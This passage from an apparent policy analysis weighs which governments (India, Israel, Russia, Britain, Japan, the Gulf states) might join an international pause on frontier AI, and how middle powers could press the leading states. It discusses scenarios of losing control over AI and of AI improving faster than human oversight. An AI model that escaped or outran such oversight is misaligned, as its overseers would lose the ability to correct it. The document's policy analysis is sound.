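Britain, India, Israel and Japan had about as little to lose as Norway, yet none of them signed the Call for Control at its launch. The model does not include the political reasons they didn't sign.

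It also assumes that a state outside the coalition benefits from the others' efforts but does them no further harm. That assumption is reasonable for air pollution, but a state that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain a military advantage over them. A coalition without one of the main developers could therefore leave its members worse off than no coalition at all.

A government that fears losing control of its own models would protect itself by stopping. Katzke (2025) models the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both stop but will race if it expects the other to. Katzke concludes that cooperation is achievable. The governments would need to show each other enough to be believed without exposing their military secrets.

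*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI competition. Players often reached international agreements, which often came under strain. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because it rests on the facilitators' observations and the players had nothing at stake.

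### What else moves governments

The leaders' stated reason in the Call for Control was fear of losing control, which is the motive that most directly supports a pause. Exposure to cyberattack can also make a government want fewer dangerous models in the world, but in June it made allies want the strongest model for their own defence.

Dependence on Washington explains less than one might expect about which governments signed. Australia, Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed despite relying on American technology, and the European Commission signed less than three months after the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica. But they were signing a request for oversight, which Washington could ignore. A demand for a halt would directly oppose American policy, so dependence would probably matter much more.

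Investment matters in the same way. Canada bought a stake in Cohere in October and signed the Paris Call in November. Nothing in the Paris Call threatened the value of that stake, but a low limit on training would.

Public opinion does not predict well which countries signed the Call for Control. The Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at about half of adults. Of those five, only Australia signed the Call at its launch. However, the survey question was about daily life, and people worried about jobs or fake videos may not want to stop frontier training.

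Some governments mainly want a say in how a pause is run. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts with only the United States and China on the governing council, but they expect to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The prospect of a seat would appeal to the Netherlands or Japan, which supply chipmaking equipment, but would do little for Kenya, which lacks similar leverage.

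### India

India's government has asked for reliable access. S. Krishnan, the senior official in its electronics and IT ministry, raised the June order with American officials at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said, according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). The Americans told him access would not be an issue for trusted partners. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reported the pledge on 26 June, when the order still applied to everyone abroad.

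India could have asked for a slowdown in September, when it hosted the BRICS summit on the weekend Amodei published his essay. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) criticises the leaders' declaration for covering access, safety and cooperation but proposing no restraint on frontier development. MK wants India to propose a temporary, verifiable pause, with evaluators inside the companies, and more tests or a halt when models reach set capability thresholds. He adds that the pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to keep their lead.

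According to the analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), India's priority for now is spreading AI through its economy and managing the consequences, because it is not at the frontier. India also gains from dealing with both Washington and Beijing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that states caught between the two can join either side or stay non-aligned, but that non-alignment has become difficult to sustain. Demanding a pause against American wishes would make it even harder.

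India's record on arms control is another obstacle. It never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. A pause treaty run by the United States and China would invite the same objection. India might accept a pause that guaranteed access to existing models and gave it a real vote. A serious AI attack on Indian payment or identity systems could quickly change the government's priorities.

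### Israel

*AI 2027* gives no motive for Israel, but there is one in the public record. In September 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned the UN General Assembly that self-taught machines might eventually control humans, and said the leading nations had to address the danger together. A year later Israel signed the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI and human rights, but the convention exempts national security and does not limit how capable models may become.

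Israel's recent interests weigh against joining a pause. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, aligning it with the United States on AI supply chains. Much of Nvidia's work on the networking equipment that links AI chips takes place in Israel. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only stated goal is to build superintelligence safely, started in 2024 with offices in California and Tel Aviv.

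The June order cut off Israelis like other foreigners, so Israel shares the allies' grievance. But it depends on Washington for weapons and for diplomatic protection at the Security Council, so it would risk a great deal by joining a European campaign against American policy. It has also stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would be wary of inspectors. A change in Washington is the most likely thing to persuade Israel to join a pause. Evidence that Iran could soon use a frontier-level model might also persuade it, though Israel could instead want better models of its own.

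### Russia

Russia would lose less from a pause than almost any other large power. It has no leading developer, American sanctions restrict its supply of advanced chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. A pause would also keep its rivals from pulling further ahead.

Russia's government wants to catch up in AI. In November 2025, President Vladimir Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Russia could not accept critical dependence on foreign models, and he called for a national effort to develop its own. At the Security Council in September, Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, which leaves little room for an international limit.

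Verification would be the hardest part of including Russia in a pause. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A government that stopped admitting inspectors to missile bases is unlikely to admit them to data centres that serve its army. Russia might publicly support a pause to embarrass Washington and still refuse inspections. It would want a veto over decisions and probably relief from sanctions. The other members would find this too much to concede to restrain a country with so few chips.

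India, Israel and Russia have already shown reluctance about a much smaller step than a pause, though on a different subject, autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the secretary-general for a report on these weapons, in a resolution that imposed no limits. India and Russia voted against it, and Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

### Britain

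Britain has come closest to describing the danger a pause would address. On 30 November Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from AISI, whose staff think, with great uncertainty, that unless something changes AI may improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

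If capabilities are outrunning control, the obvious remedies are to speed up the work on control or slow down the work on capabilities. Burnham chose four guardrails, which he hopes to turn into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain presides over the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
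- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the pace of development. The guardrail about control could require a halt if nobody found a way to meet it, but Burnham did not say so.

Burnham's caution probably has much to do with the United States. Before he met Trump in September, he said he would reassure the president that Britain planned a measured approach, and he offered Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). If Britain demanded a pause, it would lose American cooperation at once. Britain also relies on American companies to let AISI test their models, and its most important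 AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

The British public seems more willing than its government to limit AI. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 60% favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% favoured requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. But ControlAI has an interest in the results, and respondents, unlike the government, did not have to weigh a possible dispute with Washington.

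Cyberattacks may push the British government towards a pause sooner than polls do. Burnham said that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, apparently including one that forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. So far he has responded with more money for defence and testing. The G20 leaders will not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham has said the world cannot wait that long. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points to the larger problem, that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

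### Japan

Japan supports cooperation on safety while trying to become a stronger AI power. At Macron's November meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for closer international cooperation. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed the final document. However, the Dutch government's list includes Japan, which presumably joined shortly after the first version came out.

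Japan's government has little reason to propose a pause. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that it planned to declare its ambition to rank behind only the United States and China in AI. The government is also discussing how to remove rules that hinder AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*.

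Japan depends most on foreign models in cyber defence, where it relies almost entirely on foreign-made AI, according to the researcher Tasuku Kashiwamura in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*. He recommends preparing for the risks by using open-source models, among other measures. The government has chosen to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers. It added this to a draft revision of its national AI plan in June, six months after adopting the plan, because models such as Claude Mythos had increased the risk of attacks (Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*).

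Japan would probably join a pause if the United States did, and would be very unlikely to lead one that the United States opposed. Its main condition would be that the pause allow industrial AI. A limit that stopped only the largest general-purpose models would not affect most of Japan's work on robots and factories, though its suppliers of chipmaking materials could lose orders.

### The Gulf states

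The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, and Bahrain later signed the Paris Call. Saudi Arabia was not among the September signatories. The Emirati signature is more surprising than Bahrain's because the country has spent so much on AI.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses the choices open to such states, one of which is to commit fully to a superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. According to Chatham House, the Emirates did roughly this, giving up some technological independence for privileged access to American models and the Stargate data centre project in Abu Dhabi. Unlike a declaration about human control, a pause might endanger that bargain, because the Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building data centres on the expectation that demand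 for AI will keep growing.

How much the two Gulf states would lose depends on the terms of the pause. Under a ban on large training runs, their data centres could still serve existing models, which may be most of their business. A limit on new chips would hurt them far more. Both governments already need American permission to buy chips, so they would have little choice but to join if the United States accepted a pause. They also already accept American security conditions, so inspections would be a smaller change for them than for Russia.

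The positions of these states depend so much on Washington that two cases need separate answers. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| State | A pause that Washington and Beijing had already agreed | A European demand for a pause that Washington opposed |
|---|---|---|
| India | Likely to join if it kept access to existing models and had a vote | Unlikely to join |
| Israel | Likely, with restrictions on inspection | Very unlikely |
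| Russia | Uncertain, because of inspections | Might support it in words |
| Britain | Very likely | Unlikely |
| Japan | Likely | Very unlikely |
| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Likely if their data centres could keep running | Very unlikely |

### Could middle powers bring in the two leaders?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that a middle power acting alone can neither compete in an AI race nor make a superpower stop. In its model, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps growing. The race ends in one country's dominance, a war that a trailing power starts while it can still stop the leader, or a loss of control over AI. The middle power's remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies itself with one superpower and hopes that this ally wins, keeps control of its AI and then respects the middle power's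 sovereignty. The model assumes that AI will automate AI research, and its predictions are much less firm if progress levels off before then.

A group of middle powers could try to use market access to press other states to join a pause. *Earth stewardship* recounts that the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders would not get. In the first example above, a penalty of 7 on every outsider would be enough to make all 20 states join, since a state that restrains itself loses 10 and gains back 3 from its own restraint.

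Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won the AI race, and a government that believes this will not give up its lead to keep European customers. The threat of losing those customers is more likely to work on companies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms, which companies would join partly to avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The cartel would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI but would not stop either. American developers could plausibly accept inspections and report incidents in exchange for market access. Restricting access would have less effect on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download without buying them.

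Supply chains offer stronger leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together stop the supply of new advanced chips to everyone. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a halt does not need worldwide adoption if the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access. This argument is convincing for a holdout such as Russia, but less so for the United States, which designs most of the chips and helps to defend all four suppliers. American companies would also keep the millions of chips they already own, so a cut-off would at first only slow them down.

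Governments with such leverage may prefer to use it to secure access. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) distinguishes scenarios by the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the means and motive to restrict its best models, and other countries can best protect themselves by holding a position in the supply chain that it cannot do without. Forethought, a research group, goes further and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and to bargain for their future in return. Either strategy uses up the influence a country would need to demand a pause. A Dutch government that had traded lithography machines for guaranteed access could not easily threaten to withhold them a year later.

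A conditional treaty would be less risky for each state to join, because none would have to act until enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI treaty could take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. The EU and Britain have about a fifth of the output but only about 6% of the population, so they would need India to join, or several countries as populous as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

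That would give India a strong bargaining position. Russia had one under the Kyoto Protocol after the United States withdrew in 2001, and it ratified in 2004 after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Kyoto also shows the limits of winning ratification through concessions, because the treaty took effect without limiting American emissions.

The two leading states, the United States and China, could instead each promise to pause if the other did. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows that matching promises can increase cooperation, but that states free to break them behave as they would have without them. The paper's remedy is to make the promises legally binding, but without verification that would do little to reassure either country.

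Middle powers could supply inspectors, which the United States and China cannot easily do themselves because each country's inspectors would look like spies in the other's data centres. Engineers from Singapore, Switzerland or South Africa might be easier to admit, if both governments trusted them and they could report a violation without revealing what else they had seen. Burnham has already offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI planned to publish details of new international testing standards before the G20 summit in Miami.
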